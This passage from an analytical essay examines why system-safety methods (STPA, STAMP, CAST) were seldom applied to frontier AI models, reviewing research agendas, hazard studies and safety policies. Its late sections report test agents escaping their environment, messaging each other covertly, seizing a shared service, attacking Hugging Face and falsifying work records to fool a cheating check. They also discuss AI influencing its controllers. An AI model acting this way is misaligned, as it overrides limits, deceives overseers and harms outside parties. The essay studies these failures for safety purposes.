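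That last finding is a good use of STPA because it connects a technical safeguard to the person who has to make it work. The long list of hazards is less impressive. The absence of a dashboard is a missing safeguard, not a hazard as the handbook defines it, and "does not support user customization" hardly differs from "lack of personalization", the loss it is supposed to cause. The researchers pursued three of the 50 hazards, but not the hazard that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, which could kill someone.

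Reviewing the model's suggestions also takes time. At five minutes each, an engineer would need about 97 hours to read the 1,159 original hazards. Even the 50 merged hazards would come with 500 to 750 proposed safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable, and that developers may rely too heavily on the model or do a superficial job. They did not compare its output with an expert's, or test whether developers without safety training could use it well. They showed that a language model can generate material for an STPA at almost no cost, but not that it reduces the need for experts.

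*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy in tests on analyses that engineers and researchers had already built. A developer starting a new analysis has no finished version to check against. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* assigns the language model to supply a wide range of entries, ordinary software to check their structure and record who decided what, and an engineer to judge the entries. The engineer must still be able to recognise a poor hazard, a skill most of Rismani's interviewees had never had a chance to learn.

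## How far the work reached AI safety research and frontier developers

The practitioners Rismani interviewed worked on social and ethical risks. A different group of researchers, who call their field AI safety, studies accidents and misuse involving increasingly capable models. Some of them work for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These researchers could cite Leveson, recommend her methods or use them. Using STPA takes more work than a one-line citation because it requires documenting losses, hazards, a control structure and unsafe control actions in a form that other people can check.

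*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda for preventing accidents with machine learning, which other researchers often cite. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) introduced Leveson's ideas to people who govern AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to an international report on AI risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) drew lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl.

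| Work | Cites Leveson | Names STAMP or STPA | Use of system safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No | Neither appears in its references | Sets out its own categories of accident |
| Dobbe, 2022 | Yes | STPA | Recommends STPA |
| Dobbe, 2025 | Yes | Neither | Recommends system safety in general |
| Kroll and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | STAMP | Recommends research on whether STAMP suits AI |

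None of the four contains an STPA or a CAST analysis.

### A cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defines an accident as a case where a system designed for a particular task produces harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, chosen a good objective that is impractical to check often, or trained the system on poor data.

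In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues illustrate five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it. It might cover up a mess to earn its reward for a clean room. It might throw away someone's phone, because nobody can check every item it picks up. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also carry habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

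An STPA analyst would recognise most of these problems. Pushing a wet mop into a socket is an unsafe control action, and covering a mess corrupts the feedback about whether the room is clean. But the analysis would also include the people around the robot. Someone decided to let it experiment near live sockets, and someone receives the complaints about missing phones and may or may not be able to switch it off. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the robot ask people in the office whether they have lost anything, but they focus on how it could learn to behave well when it can ask only rarely. They leave open who should act on the answers.

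"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, cites nothing by Leveson among its 170 references. It does mention a neighbouring group of researchers who study the safety of systems that interact with the physical world and had mathematically verified the collision avoidance system for US aircraft. The paper notes that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. That is a good reason to doubt formal verification, but not STPA, which doesn't require proofs about a component's internal workings.

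Amodei and colleagues also borrow an idea from software engineering that would fit well into an STPA. A software component normally comes with a contract, a statement of what it will do if its inputs meet certain conditions. Most learned components have only an implicit contract that they should work if the data they receive in use resemble the training data. Amodei and colleagues call this condition hard to check and rarely true in practice, and want researchers to find weaker conditions that are easier to reason about. Such a contract could give the designers of the braking system a list of conditions in which to distrust the pedestrian detector.

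The agenda is less helpful for systems that advise people. Amodei and colleagues write that a system that only makes recommendations typically has limited potential for harm, compared with one that controls machinery directly. This is reasonable for speech systems, which are their example. The opioid score is a counterexample. It only shows a doctor a number, but a doctor who fears a warning letter may refuse treatment because of it. The danger comes from the doctor's relationship with the state, which someone looking only at the model and its objective would miss.

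### Whether older methods carry over to machine learning

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed a second agenda. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also worked on the first. The paper argues that existing hardware and software engineering alone cannot make machine learning safe. People write the instructions in an ordinary program, but a trained model's behaviour depends on numerical weights that nobody can readily interpret. Testing the model on particular cases tells developers little about other cases, and short patches cannot remove all its errors. The model has no separate modules, so the cause of an error is hard to locate, and it may acquire capabilities that nobody planned.

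Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, so researchers should expect software safety methods not to carry over to machine learning.

Leveson had used the first half of this argument to justify STAMP. The second half may be right about methods that depend on reading code or dividing a program into parts. Qi and colleagues had that difficulty when they tried to draw a control structure inside a neural network. But an analyst can treat the whole model as one box and ask what the people and machines around it do when it is wrong, which is how Rismani found the late filtering requirements. The argument is therefore a reason to test STPA on learned systems, and perhaps to extend it, but not to dismiss it in advance.

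Hendrycks and colleagues take ideas from older safety research. They expect that advanced models may one day be operated by "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous operations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control with few catastrophes. They propose detectors that would warn operators about unusual inputs or behaviour, with few false alarms so that operators do not start ignoring them. In STPA terms, such a detector provides feedback, and an analyst would ask who receives the warning, how quickly, and whether that person has the authority to stop the model. In the Uber crash, the operator had the authority to take over, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

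Hendrycks and colleagues call the agenda's fourth research area "systemic safety", by which they mean using machine learning to reduce wider risks to how people handle these systems, for example by defending against cyberattacks. The term is easily confused with Leveson's "system safety", the practice of analysing a whole system for hazards and controlling them. A researcher could make progress on systemic safety without drawing a control structure.

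*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Google DeepMind researchers, takes a similar position. It says that some general software safety engineering applies to AI but, citing work by Hendrycks, concludes that developers cannot rely on that alone. This position is compatible with using STPA as one method among several.

### Seven lessons from Leveson

Some researchers thought the 2016 agenda focused too narrowly on the model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe first presented at a workshop in 2020, matches three of the agenda's problems with real cases that fit their definitions. Raji and Dobbe then examine which difficulties in each case the definition leaves out.

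Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, uses one of their examples, software that predicts where crimes will happen. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police spend 60% of their patrol time in the first. About 60% of recorded arrests will come from that district. A model trained on those records will predict more crime there, which may lead police to send more patrols. Developers can adjust the model until its output meets a mathematical definition of fairness, but officers still decide whom to stop and arrest, and those decisions produce the next training data. An analyst would need to treat the police as part of the system to see this loop.

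Dobbe's 2022 chapter draws seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and pairs each with a practical strategy. STPA comes under the fifth lesson, that reliable software is not necessarily safe. Dobbe recommends using STPA to work out what software must and must not do, and suggests extending it to how companies obtain software. Many companies now build AI products on bundled services from a few large cloud providers. A customer may be unable to change a service to meet a safety requirement, and an STPA that included the supplier could reveal this before the customer depends on the service.

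Dobbe's chapter does not work through an STPA. It comes closest when it discusses childcare benefits in the Netherlands, where officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that a risk classification system had played a part. Dobbe examines the case using four conditions that Leveson sets for any controller.

| Condition | What a controller needs | What was missing, according to Dobbe |
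|---|---|---|
| Goal | Objectives and safety constraints to enforce | Any safeguard against harming families |
| Action | A way to affect the process | Nothing, since the system informed decisions about families |
| Observability | Feedback about the state of the process | Legitimate inputs |
| Model | A model of the process | Any representation of what a false accusation does to a family |

This shows how Leveson's concepts apply to a government office as well as to a factory. Dobbe goes further, claiming that officials would "naturally" have identified the hazards if their model had included the effects on people. As with the Tempe crash, that is hard to know after the event. Officials might have identified the danger to families and still thought that catching fraud mattered more. Supporting the claim would require showing who could have stopped the accusations, what they knew at the time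 and why they did not act, as a CAST analysis does.

Dobbe also discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. The NTSB found that the car's automation was not designed to identify a crossing truck, and that it let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe infers that the design must prevent long periods of inattention, and that Tesla must either enable the system to detect crossing trucks or restrict it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. These are constraints in STPA's sense, and an analyst would next assign each one to a controller. For example, the car's software might have to keep Autopilot off on roads where traffic can cross, which would require reliable information about the road.

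Dobbe is harsher about large language models, which he calls "unsafe by design" because they are complex and flexible and developers struggle to impose reasonable requirements on them. He supports this with research on the harm they do to the environment, people and culture, rather than with a hazard analysis of any particular product. The judgement seems too broad, because a model that suggests names for a pet needs far fewer safeguards than one that suggests doses of insulin. He also warns against expecting too much of system safety, because AI's flexibility makes it hard to write a good process model or control structure. He adds that such methods always redraw or reinforce power relationships, and wants the people who could be harmed to take part in the design.

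### A definition in an international report

In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI and technical methods for reducing them. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for it. System safety appears at the start of the report's third part, on reducing risk. As Dobbe quotes it, the report describes an approach "to identify and control hazards throughout a system's life cycle" using both engineering and management. For general-purpose AI, according to the report, this includes understanding how hardware, software, organisations and people interact.

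Leveson would probably accept that description. But Dobbe points out that the report's executive summary and recommendations don't mention system safety, and that its other definitions are narrower. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or content filters, which leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. An analyst who applied these definitions to the opioid score would examine the software and what it displays, but not the doctor.

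Dobbe mainly objects that researchers confuse the safety of a system with the reliability of a model. He argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority more efficiently. Aircraft fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots get new measurements during the flight and are trained to handle sudden changes in weather, so the rest of the system makes up for a bad forecast.

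Both examples are sound, but the objection doesn't apply to the whole report, whose definition of safety also mentions use for "nefarious purposes", which goes beyond reliability. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon is trying to prevent a particular harm, even if the refusal sometimes fails. An analyst using STPA could still improve this work by treating the refusal as one safeguard among several and asking who notices when it fails and what they can do about it.

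Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since nobody can judge software safe without knowing where people will use it. He suggests that simpler models that engineers can analyse would make more sense in many dangerous settings. This advice is practical for a hospital choosing software but less useful to a company that has already released a general-purpose model, because the hospital's choice does not affect what the model's other users do.

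He also saw an opportunity in Europe, where officials and experts were drafting a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. The draft assigned technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups. Dobbe considered this a common mistake, since many hazards arise from how people and technology interact. He proposed system safety as a blueprint for combining the two kinds of measures, but did not apply it to a model or write requirements for the code. The response refers readers to *From Silos to Systems*, which he co-wrote with Rismani as a follow-up to the image generator study and which does contain analyses.

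### Lessons from disasters

Kroll and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well its model scores. The paper's title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about American cars. Carmakers had blamed crashes on drivers and roads, and Nader argued that car design mattered too. The AUC in the title stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model separates one kind of case from another.

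The paper identifies six weaknesses that contributed to past disasters and attributes them to AI companies too: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, reluctance to hear bad news, the assumption that safe components make a safe system, and a habit of passing responsibility to operators. For example, about two and a half years before a bank run brought down Silicon Valley Bank, a test by its own risk staff showed that its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. The historical cases are detailed, but the evidence about AI companies is thinner. The paper's summary table lists symptoms such as safety reviews that cannot stop a launch, but does not name the companies where they occur.

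They also use the Tempe crash as an example of an operator who takes the blame for a wider failure. Their account calls Elaine Herzberg a bicyclist, although she was on foot. The error does not affect their point about blame, but an analyst drawing the control structure would have to get this detail right, because the difference between a cyclist and a pedestrian was central to what Uber's software got wrong.

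Kroll and colleagues recommend research on STAMP because it includes management and regulators and has helped engineers find hazards in similar systems. They consider an objection that goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow. It holds that if accidents come from complexity, each added control makes the system more complex and could cause new accidents. Volvo and Uber, for example, considered their braking systems incompatible and kept one of them switched off. Following Leveson, Kroll and colleagues reply that a new control can help if analysts derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. Removing the hazard is better still, because it can reduce both risk and complexity.

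They do not know whether STAMP will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere, or whether it needs changes for systems that learn from examples instead of following a written procedure. They also worry that translating social harms into engineering terms could leave out much of what matters about those harms. They add that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may take passing it as proof that the system is safe.

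The paper's conclusion is more confident, claiming "substantial progress" in making AI systems fit for important uses with this approach. This claim is hard to reconcile with the open questions and goes further than the opioid and image generator studies support, since neither tested whether its findings made anything safer.

Kroll and colleagues list the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues among works that treat AI as a completely new technology for which traditional safety concepts will not work. This is partly fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues did expect software safety methods to fail. But they also recommended learning from high reliability organisations, as Kroll and colleagues do, and both papers discuss Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX. The two groups disagree more about which risks matter. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about the risk of hypothetical future AI and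 want the field to concentrate on present harms, especially to marginalised people. STAMP does not require this choice. An analyst can list the loss of human control over an AI system as a loss, and researchers have begun to study it this way, as in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*.

### Google Research and the other groups

Several of the people who recommend system safety for AI have also studied it together. Kroll and colleagues cite five works that recommend STAMP. Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart or both co-wrote three of them: the 2023 paper by Jatho's team, the image generator study and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Dobbe wrote or co-wrote the other two, his 2022 chapter and a study of machine learning in the public sector. The five citations are therefore weaker evidence of wide support than five independent recommendations would be.

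Most of this work also appeared in venues on the use and governance of technology, where a researcher who trains frontier models could easily miss it. Rismani's interviews appeared at a conference on human factors in computing, and the image generator study at one on AI, ethics and society. Dobbe's chapter is in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, and the public sector study is in *Government Information Quarterly*.

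Google is the frontier developer with the closest connection to this research. Smart works at Google Research and helped write both of Rismani's 2023 papers as well as *Unsafe at any AUC*. But his involvement does not show that Google has adopted the method. In 2026, Smart and his co-authors still listed whether STAMP is useful for AI as an open question.

Kroll and colleagues do describe one Google practice, site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running. Its main tool is an error budget, the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to accept. For example, a service that must be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When a team exceeds its budget, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Managers can overrule them, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

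An error budget could help with one problem from the image generator study, where the diagram showed nobody with the authority to delay training until the filtering requirements arrived. If managers had accepted the rule beforehand, the responsible ML team could use it to insist on a delay. Kroll and colleagues distinguish this practice from safety, however. Site reliability engineers aim for an acceptable amount of failure, while safety engineers try to prevent defined losses altogether. For example, an image generator could meet its availability target every month and still produce fake nudes of real people.

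Dobbe's two works and *Unsafe at any AUC* do not report a frontier developer applying STAMP or STPA to one of its own models.

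## Why control-structure analysis was seldom applied to frontier models

Some possible reasons why developers seldom used STAMP or STPA on frontier models come from machine learning practitioners who said what put them off. Others are inferences from what the developers did instead.

| Possible reason | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model has no fixed use | Practitioners said this in Rismani's 2022 interviews |
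| The inside of a network does not divide into controllers | Practitioners said this in 2022, and Rismani's team met the problem in 2023 |
| Developers' policies depend on capability thresholds | Inference from the policies |
| Companies lacked expertise, time and incentives | Practitioners said this in several interview studies |
| AI safety researchers seldom read the work | Inference from where it appeared |
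| No study showed that STPA prevents harm in learned systems | Practitioners asked for such evidence in 2022 |
| A model might pursue aims of its own | Inference from how STPA works |

The practitioners worked on many kinds of product, so their stated reasons are only indirect evidence about frontier developers. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looked at the developers' published safety policies. The policies mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but Mylius found no detailed description of a systematic way to look for hazards.

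### Choosing one use

An analyst can't list the losses from a model that people may use for anything. Mylius avoided this problem by choosing one use. In his scenario, an AI company lets a language-model agent (a model that carries out tasks by running other software) help with its research, and the agent might send confidential code outside the company. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then took one loss and one hazard through the remaining steps. The causes he found ranged from a software bug to commercial pressure on the people who could stop the agent, and some combined a technical weakness with a human one.

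The analysis has gaps. All six losses fall on the AI company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis might add others, such as harm to national security. The four hazards he prints are all actions by the agent, such as sending out sensitive data. Under the handbook's definition, these are closer to unsafe control actions, because a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as outsiders having access to the code. He worked from a published scenario, so nobody knows whether his diagram would match a real company.

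A developer whose model has thousands of uses would have to repeat the analysis many times. Mylius expects that analysts could reuse much of the work, as carmakers do with AUTOSAR, a shared software framework, but he analysed only one scenario, so this is untested. Rismani spent about 12 hours on each image generator analysis. At that rate, a thousand uses would take 12,000 hours, or roughly seven years of one person's work. A large developer could staff that, but it would probably have more trouble identifying the uses.

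Practitioners doubted that anyone could analyse a general-purpose model as such because it has no fixed use. That doesn't explain why developers also left out their own internal uses, which they know in detail. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An analyst could have drawn a boundary around the test, since its purpose, tools and staff were all known.

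### Leaving the network closed

An analyst can apply STPA to a model without drawing a control structure inside the network, which DeepSTPA showed to be difficult. Mylius treated the model as a single box and looked for hazards in how people and software interact with it. Leveson and Thomas include the analysis of organisations among STPA's uses, although analysts cannot divide a manager's mind into parts either.

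A second attempt also did not look inside the model. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to study how people might lose control of AI systems. They started from a simple loop with one controller and one controlled process, and noted that an AI model could be either. For each part of the loop, including the control algorithm, process model, sensors and actuators, they wrote prompts about how AI could make it fail. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

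Language-model agents may suit STPA better than chatbots do, because an agent sends commands to other software, and an analyst can list those commands and ask when each would be dangerous. A chatbot's answer has an effect only if a reader acts on it. Researchers have begun to connect STPA with agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) cites both the *STPA Handbook* and Mylius's study alongside work on limiting what agents may access. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool, derives 21 principles for what the tool writes and eight for the system around it, and ties each one to the specific point in the working code that enforces it.

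The difficulty of seeing inside a model therefore does little to explain why developers did no analysis at all. It does limit what an analysis could teach them, because an analyst who treats the model as a black box can examine what happens after a bad command but not why the model gave it.

### Thresholds and probabilities

After 2023, developers had their own procedure, the frontier AI safety policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as protocols that leading AI companies adopt to keep the risks of their models acceptable. According to Mylius, they consist of "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company will take protective measures it chose in advance.

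The people who apply a policy like this need test results that show whether a model can, for example, break into a well-defended network. An STPA lists unsafe control actions and their causes, which does not answer that question. It also does not estimate the probability of an accident, which Leveson considers a strength.

Leveson gives her full argument in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019). A risk matrix is a table in which engineers rate each event by severity and likelihood. Leveson thinks they can judge severity reasonably well if they start from the losses that matter to stakeholders, but that nobody can predict likelihood accurately, because new systems differ from those that supplied the accident figures and people change how they use a system over time. Likelihood is even harder to estimate for software. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out and install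 a spare, but software does not wear out, so a failure rate based on wear does not apply, and a second copy would contain the same design error. She writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, which careful programming does not correct.

Leveson's main example is an upgrade of the Black Hawk, a US military helicopter. The official assessment rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the helicopter had backup hardware and its makers had developed the software rigorously. When her group applied STPA, it found realistic scenarios leading to every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable. She calls these scenarios "relatively likely", so her approach does not entirely avoid judging likelihood. For engineers who must fill in a risk matrix, she proposes judging likelihood by the strength of the controls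 that could prevent a hazard.

The argument applies only partly to learned models, because developers can measure how often a model does something dangerous. After the July breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack computer systems outside its task. When the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the original test conditions.

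That result also supports Leveson, because a rate that changes a hundredfold with the model's surroundings is not a property of the model. Anyone quoting the rate has to state the conditions, and relying on it requires making sure that those conditions still hold, which is a control problem.

Mylius sees no conflict between thresholds and STPA. If an analyst finds that a control works only while a model lacks some skill, the company needs a threshold for that skill. The people in the control structure can then use test results to learn what the model can do. This argument is good in principle, but a team that already has a threshold and a test has no pressing reason to add another method.

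Threshold policies probably explain much of the neglect since 2023, but not the neglect before then, when no such policies existed. OpenAI still emphasised capability in September 2026, when Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety regulation that was "capability-based". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also lists ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, among the standards that inform the company's approach. Such standards require a company to assess its risks but generally let it choose the method.

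### Safety cases

Some researchers want developers to go beyond thresholds and write a safety case, as SMIRK's developers did for their pedestrian braking system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in terms of a given context. The developer therefore has to state that context, which again raises the question of whether the model has a fixed use.

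STPA could provide the structure for such an argument. In Mylius's pattern, the top claim is that the system is safe to use in a certain setting. That claim rests on claims that none of the listed losses will happen, and each of those rests on claims about the hazards that could cause the loss. The argument continues through the control actions, the ways each could be unsafe, and the loss scenarios, down to evidence that a particular safeguard works. If the company changes a safeguard, it can follow the links upward to see which claims it must reconsider.

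Mylius argues that a company can't be highly confident in a safety case unless it has searched for hazards systematically. That seems right, but a systematic search can still start from the wrong losses. A safety case built on his six losses could be complete at every level and contain nothing about harm to anyone outside the company.

STPA might also correct a weakness of safety cases. People arguing that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their argument, whereas an STPA analyst starts by asking how the system could cause a loss. A company could have one team write the safety case and another run the STPA, then check whether the safety case addresses every scenario found in the STPA.

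Mylius cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that deserve high confidence, partly because adequate security is so hard to achieve. A useful case would also have to cover training and testing as well as release, because the model that did most of the damage in the July breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

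### Money, skills and incentives

Practitioners complained that STPA takes a lot of labour and that few people know it. Mylius expected AI companies to raise the same objections, and to add that the method would slow them down in a fast-moving business.

His best reply is a pilot study at Google, which Tim Falzone and John Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to analyse the reliability of a Google service. They found defects and concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas is not a neutral judge of the method, and it is easier to recognise a defect as important once it has caused an incident. The study also concerned an online service, not an AI model. But it shows that the company could find the people and the time, which came to about five months of one person's work if each engineer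 worked half-time.

Frontier developers spend far more on other safety work than a control-structure analysis would cost. For example, the outside investigators of the July breach estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for why the largest companies seldom used the method.

Of the seven explanations, a lack of skills and incentives probably accounts for the most, because it applies before and after 2023 and to internal uses as well as products. A developer could send two engineers on a course, but they would need a manager who wanted the results and colleagues willing to describe how they really worked. Standards and regulations give carmakers an outside reason to learn STPA. Frontier developers had no comparable reason before 2022, and the policies they have written since then let them choose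 their own method.

### What AI safety researchers read

The separation of venues plausibly explains why STPA was seldom applied to frontier models up to 2022, but it is a less convincing explanation for the years since. According to Mylius, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett made the case for STPA in 2023, in a review of risk assessment methods for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence. Mylius did his own study as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Thomas commented on it. Barrett and colleagues thank Mylius for describing his experience with the method. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, some developer would probably have published a trial by now. The separation probably delayed the idea by a few years, but developers' slowness to use it afterwards must have had other causes.

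### Evidence that the method prevents harm

The studies of the opioid score, the image generator and the drone could not give practitioners the evidence they wanted. Mylius compared his results with an existing safety argument for the same scenario and found causes that the argument had left out. But its writers had not meant it to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found those causes.

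Leveson describes a case from conventional engineering in which her group applied STPA to the software-intensive positioning system of a new naval vessel. The navy relied on the official risk assessment, ignored the STPA and put the vessel into service. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" one of the scenarios in the STPA.

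The story is weak evidence because Leveson developed the method and her wording leaves it unclear how closely the scenario matched the accident. An analysis that lists hundreds of scenarios also has a good chance of including something like the next accident. To judge the prediction, a reader would need to know how many other scenarios the analysts listed and whether they marked this one as urgent.

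Lack of evidence is a good reason for caution, but developers did not apply the same standard to other methods. The first frontier safety policy appeared in the same year that METR proposed the idea, so the company that wrote it can't have waited for proof that such policies prevent accidents. The missing evidence probably discouraged individual teams from proposing STPA, but it does not explain why companies chose workshops and thresholds, which had no better record.

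### The reports on the Hugging Face breach

The breach was an obvious case for OpenAI to analyze with CAST, the accident analysis method based on STAMP. OpenAI did not use CAST in its technical report of 26 August 2026, which never mentions CAST, STPA or STAMP. It grouped its lessons under security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

On the same day, outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on what the agents did and how they reasoned. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The report's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and plans for improvement, so it could not have been a full CAST analysis.

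The investigation also covered a narrow period. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators give the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later. Much of what would interest a CAST analyst happened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were breaking out of their test environments. The following table draws on OpenAI's account.

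| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a shared service to communicate | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed tests on 7 July |
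| 19 July | A new alert led to the same kind of test | OpenAI began stopping the test that day and linked it to the breach the next day |

An analyst would recognise two unsafe control actions. On 27 June, staff did not stop a test although its agents were communicating outside their intended limits. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted tests before anyone had made sure the agents could no longer communicate. The incident-response managers had a false process model because they did not know how important the agents' messages were. Their colleagues had seen such messages in May and June.

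The design of the test provides a third candidate. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. "The test team gives an agent an impossible task while the agent can reach a shared service" is an unsafe control action with a definite context. It suggests a requirement to remove such tasks or give agents a way to report them, which would work even if nobody had found the flaws in the software.

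OpenAI reached several of the conclusions a CAST analyst might have. It plans to set out who may pause a test, which kinds of behaviour they must report, and to whom. It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the June alert reached responders, who understood where the activity came from and let the test continue. The more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

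OpenAI's report does not explain why the advice of 27 June seemed reasonable to the people who gave it. They may have thought the test environment was secure, that agents in a hacking test were bound to behave this way, or that they lacked the authority to stop it. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. OpenAI writes that it is reviewing its response to such incidents separately, so it may have an answer internally.

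METR has proposed that companies log incidents like this and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions would be what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment conditions produced them. Such an investigation would go further into the model than CAST does, but answering these questions would not by itself reveal why a person on duty let a test continue.

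The absence of CAST from these reports shows that, four years after the early studies, the method was still not a standard tool at a leading developer, even for an accident in which people, software and learned models all played a part. CAST would not necessarily have found more. OpenAI found organisational failures without it, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash.

### A model with aims of its own

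STPA assigns requirements to controllers and assumes that designers can either make each controller meet them or arrange the rest of the system to compensate. A model that pursued its own aims might follow a requirement during tests and ignore it later, or treat it as an obstacle. Barrett and colleagues leave alignment out of their framework and call the framework's use on artificial general intelligence an open question. It also does not yet cover systems of several agents, models that modify themselves, or systems in which nobody is clearly in control.

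The July agents illustrate the difficulty. They wanted to pass the test, with no hidden purpose beyond that, and wrongly believed that a program would check the record of their work for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had partly succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the records they examined. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

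This kind of false feedback differs from the Mars lander's, which was accidental and could be filtered out by an engineer who knew about it. An agent that wants to mislead may try another method once the engineer has blocked its first. The analyst would have to require feedback that the agent can't alter, and could not assume that two sources of feedback fail independently if the agent has access to both.

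STPA can accommodate some of this. Analysts already use it for security, where a human attacker tries to defeat the controls. The doctor who turned away patients to protect her average score also had her own aims. Mylius assumed that his agent might be untrustworthy and looked for requirements on the people and software around it. An analyst also doesn't need to predict the exact flaw an agent will exploit. Someone who drew the July test environment would have seen that all the agents shared one service with an outside connection, and could have asked what would happen if they gained control of it.

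The method is less useful when a model can influence the people who are supposed to control it. Barrett and colleagues describe a view in which the AI comes to control its human controllers, which would reverse the arrows in the diagram. Jatho's team recommended examining control relationships in both directions. An analyst could do that here, but would have to guess what arguments or favours a very capable model might offer.

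This explanation for the early neglect is weak. The frontier models of 2022 could not have carried out anything like the July attack, and the practitioners who hesitated over STPA at the time gave other reasons. The explanation matters more for the future, because it is the only one that identifies a difficulty that may grow as models improve. Developers can hire people who know STPA, and researchers can test whether it works, but no amount of training in the method will enable an analyst to determine a model's goals.
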